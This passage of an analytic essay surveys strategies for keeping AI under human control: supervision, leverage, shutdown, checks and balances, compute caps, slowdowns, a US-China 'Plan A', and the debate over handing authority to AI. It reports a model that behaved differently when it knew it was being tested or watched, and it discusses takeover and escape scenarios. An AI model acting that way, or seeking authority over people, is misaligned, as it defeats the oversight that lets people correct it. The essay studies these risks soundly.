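| Alignment and supervision | Operators' control of their systems | Developers notice problems while they can still fix them | Systems behave well only when watched, or a few people misuse obedient ones |
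| Keeping leverage | People's bargaining position | AI needs something that people can withhold | AI learns to do without it, or withholding it costs people too much |
| Dividing power | Citizens' control of institutions | Each centre of power can and will check the others | The centres collude, or all rely on the same AI system |
| Limiting or slowing development | Humanity's ability to change course | Rivals accept the limits and inspectors catch cheats | Someone cheats, or the agreement collapses |

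### Keeping AI systems obedient

AI companies rely mainly on alignment and supervision. They train models to follow instructions and accept correction, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. Some researchers became more confident in this approach in early 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Models turned out to learn a good deal about human values from human writing, and progress has been gradual enough for developers to learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models.

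Developers can only learn from mistakes that they see, and mistakes are getting harder to see. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, the model could tell that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Learning step by step also takes time, and developers will have less of it between model generations if AI takes over AI research.

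Even complete success would protect only the people whom the systems obey, so alignment has to come with some other protection against those people.

### Keeping something that AI systems need

Mohseni argues that people can do well without alignment only if AI depends on what they supply or if they can penalize it heavily. He draws on biology, where partners often enforce cooperation by withholding something. Soybeans, for example, feed bacteria that live in their roots and supply them with nitrogen. In 2003 the biologist Toby Kiers and colleagues reported that when they prevented some of the bacteria from supplying nitrogen, the plants seemed to cut the oxygen supply to those bacteria, which then reproduced only about half as much. This worked because the bacteria could not get oxygen elsewhere and because the plant could respond to each cluster of bacteria separately. People would likewise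 need both something to withhold and a way to tell which AI systems were cooperating.

Governments could gauge how much leverage people still have over AI systems by tracking how long the systems would keep running without human help. A data centre needs electricity, cooling, repairs and replacement chips. If it could run without people for three days one year and for three months a few years later, people would have lost a lot of leverage, even if nobody had noticed a change in the AI's behaviour.

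A shutdown also has to be physically possible. That requires power switches that work by hand, engineers who practise using them, and no AI-run software between the engineer and the switch. The country also has to be able to manage without AI for a while. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan took all its nuclear reactors offline within about 14 months, although they had supplied nearly 30% of its electricity. It could do this because it had other power stations, though it paid heavily for imported fuel to run them. A country whose hospitals and food deliveries could not run without AI would be much slower to switch it off. Keeping human staff who can take over is expensive, so a company that does it will find it hard to compete with one that doesn't.

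Whoever can shut down an AI system also gains power. One solution is to let any one of several authorities stop a system but require most of them to agree before it restarts. This would make false alarms and sabotage more common, but it would also make it harder for one official to protect a system that served him.

People should also make binding arrangements early, while they still have strong bargaining power. These could include citizens' shares in AI companies, limits built into chips, and perhaps some of the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems. A law that a future parliament can repeal is a weak constraint if AI companies are by then the largest political donors. A limit built into hardware is harder to remove, but also harder to correct if it is a mistake.

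### Dividing power among four kinds of actor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues look to constitutional law for a way to stop any one party from dominating. They treat people, the state, enterprises and some AI systems as four actors, map the power each has over the others, and propose checks and balances among them. They also want authority spread over many institutions and levels, as in a federal country.

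They object mainly that existing law treats AI as a familiar kind of thing. The European Union's AI Act, for example, borrows heavily from product safety law, so many of its duties apply when a system comes to market, after the developer has made the important design choices. Laws about individual rights deal with one person's complaint at a time, so they miss a system's combined effect. A system that ranks job applicants might treat each of them lawfully and still determine, across a thousand employers, what kind of person gets hired.

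Checks on all four actors might work like this in a hospital that uses an AI system to decide whose operation comes first. The state could inspect the system before the hospital came to depend on it. Patients could appeal to a doctor who had the authority to overrule it. The hospital could keep a contract with a second supplier so that the first could not dictate terms. A separate AI system could look for patterns that no single patient would notice. These checks would cost money and slow decisions down, but most of them could start now, without any agreement with China.

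AI fits awkwardly into a scheme of checks and balances, which works partly because each branch of government wants to protect its own power. An AI system that obeys its developer has no separate interest to protect, so it adds to the developer's power and cannot check it. One with its own interests might check the developer, but people would then be relying on a system whose goals they don't know. The best candidates are AI systems that answer to someone else, such as a court or a patients' group. Even these would fail together if they all ran on the same model.

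Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies. It therefore leaves out China and the rivalry with China that gives democratic governments a reason to relax their own checks.

### Not building autonomous general AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people should not build the kind of AI that could replace them. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he says the danger comes from combining three properties: high intelligence, generality and autonomy. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is very capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would allow powerful tools with one or two of the properties but stop developers from combining all three at a high level.

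He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run a model, and strict liability for companies whose systems come close to the combination. Governments could enforce the caps by tracking advanced chips, since very few factories make them.

This would protect people's jobs and political influence as well as their safety, because tools still need people to use them. It would also avoid the question of who should control a superintelligence. But it would mean giving up everything that only autonomous systems could do, and companies have already built much of their business on AI agents. The caps would also be hard to set. If the computing power behind leading models doubles every six months, developers would reach a cap set at twice today's level within six months. Better algorithms also make smaller models as capable as large ones used to be, so a cap would have to fall over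 time, which would mean restricting models that people already used.

In the United States, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But a national ban does not bind other countries, and an international one needs inspectors. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees.

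### Slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep building more capable AI, but more slowly. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this has changed, and that an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of how fast AI is now helping to build its successors, and because of the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

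Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, he would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

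On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would go further. It would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This wait would slow development by a larger proportion as AI research sped up. If each generation takes 120 days, adding 90 makes it 210, so progress runs at 57% of its former speed. If AI cuts the time to 30 days, the same wait makes it 120, so progress runs at 25% of the speed it would have without the wait. But developers could keep using the previous model for research during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

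Amodei needs governments because companies seem unlikely to slow down much by themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, polled about a hundred people by show of hands, some 40% of them from leading AI companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), they typically expected that the first company to automate its AI research would be three months ahead of its rivals and would give up one month of that lead for safety. Amodei wants a year or two. A show of hands is weak evidence, but it fits what companies have done so far. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security, and Anthropic delayed one by at least six weeks. As Rodriguez explains, every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety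 rules that it might relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Companies that agreed to slow down together might also break competition law, so Amodei wants an exemption. Critics see self-interest in this. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes Aidan Gomez, the founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who asks whether a few dominant firms should set the rules for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that companies can slow down whenever they like without government help. Any single company can do so, but one that slows down alone mostly hands its lead to others. Gomez's objection is harder to answer, because rules that apply only to the largest models would spare smaller firms the expense of complying but also make it harder for them to catch up.

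Paul Christiano wants to go further than Amodei, who calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now and may have to stop. He wants them to use the time to build the security and governance they would need to slow down more later. Christiano and Wiblin list transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination among his proposals.

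Any delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a two-year delay would lead to 40 million more deaths, about 0.5% of the world's population. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than half a percentage point. Christiano's estimates of the risk are far higher, so he can accept a long delay. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly stay under control, or that a delay would achieve little, would not accept one.

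### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an international slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before AI would have taken over AI research, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

The two governments do not need to trust each other, because they jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the project's estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of all chips, and that a secret effort using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. The two countries then raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most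 brilliant humans and use those systems, which are locked in guarded data centres, to work out how to align stronger ones.

Plan A aims to avoid the trade-off between concentrating AI in a few hands and spreading it among many. Under the plan, developers publish all AI research and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so no company gets far ahead, but one worldwide limit applies to all of them. The deal can't last forever, because treaties break down and better technology makes cheating easier. For example, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

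In the scenario, the United States and China enforce the deal by each threatening to destroy the other's computers if it cheats. The United States keeps nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China's data centres are in Canada under the same arrangement.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a failure could be much worse because the world's computing power keeps growing while the deal holds, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. If such progress would have taken a year without the deal, it would take about 15 days (365 ÷ 5²) if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 14 hours (365 ÷ 5⁴ days) if it collapsed in 2040.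 If one side cheated, the other might not notice in time.

In Plan A, the country that has to punish a cheat might also decide not to respond, for fear of retaliation. The same fear deters countries from launching nuclear attacks. If China bombed American data centres, it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy robots and chip factories to stop the Americans from rebuilding quickly, and the Americans would do the same to China.

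Suppose China's economy is worth 100 and would be worth 20 after such an exchange. If China did nothing, it would keep the 100 unless AI escaped human control, which would leave it with nothing. It should carry out its threat only if it puts the chance of losing control above 80%. If the exchange destroyed only data centres and left China with 70, a chance above 30% would be enough. The threat therefore becomes less credible as more of the economy runs on AI. China would also be more willing to carry out the threat if it expected the United States to use a victory in the AI race against it, but Forethought points out that destroying the data centres would not help China win. China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to about a tenth as much, because the chips that each country had put in storage would survive.

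Forethought suggests freezing the hardware supply and letting software improve slowly. If the freeze went badly, governments could add computers later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy computers that the economy relied on. The drawbacks are that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that more efficient models may reason in ways that people cannot read.

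Plan A also needs two rival governments to put long-term safety ahead of winning. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. China does have a selfish reason to accept, because it is behind and the deal would let it catch up. For the same reason, an American president would struggle to win support for the deal at home.

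### The dispute over handover

In Plan A, humans eventually give up some control through a handover, which means deliberately giving AI systems authority over major decisions in a way that may not be reversible. Around 2040, once humans are very sure that AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while politicians continue to run everyday policy. If a president ordered a nuclear strike for no good reason, the AI could refuse.

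Few people in the AI industry defend the idea so openly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writes about this reticence in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. He thinks many people in the field assume that human primacy will end but seldom say so. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects competition to push owners and managers to stop interfering with AI systems that work faster without them.

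According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees close to Dario Amodei believe people will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic disputed this, and Amodei replied the same day that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". In his full statement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares rule by AI to autocracy and argues that people should not trade self-government for efficiency, even if an autocrat made better decisions. He has a mixed view of letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, and accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

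Those rivals had opposed a handover just as firmly. Earlier that month Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in a review of the dispute that Leike also rejected the view Ball describes. Hardly anyone with power in the industry publicly supports a handover, and Axios relied on unnamed sources for its account of what people at Anthropic think.

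Mowshowitz thinks the people who reject handover have no plan of their own. He considers every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, either worse or too unstable to last. His criticism is fair to Altman and Wang, whose statements describe an aim but not a way to achieve it. It is less fair to Boaz Barak, who proposes using aligned AI systems to monitor the others so that misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. But Barak says people will lose control on the current path. His proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that he does not know a good way to set one.

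Amodei's waiting periods and safety tests might provide part of that cap, but they would leave open how voters could stay in charge of systems whose advice they could no longer judge. Aguirre argues against building such systems, which makes his position the most consistent of those that reject handover, though perhaps the hardest to enforce.

Opposing a handover to AI in principle also does little to prevent a gradual one. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told critics that, for decades, the organisations most committed to the future of machines have been the most successful. If that continues, companies and governments could hand decisions to AI one at a time without choosing to give up control. Preventing this would take rules that also bind competitors, such as a requirement that a person approve certain decisions, and the people approving them would need enough time and knowledge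 to refuse.

Some transfers of authority are much easier to reverse than others. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates, but the Treasury kept the right to overrule it in an emergency and Parliament can take the power back. An AI system could set interest rates on the same terms. Control of nuclear weapons could be harder to take back, because people might have to take the weapons from a system that could use them. It also matters whether an AI system can start an action or only block one. A system that can only refuse to launch missiles can't begin a war, though it could leave a country defenceless. Forethought suggests giving AI systems the power to start an attack. To make Plan A's threat believable, highly reliable systems would be allowed to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation of the agreement, which is meant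 to keep humans in control.
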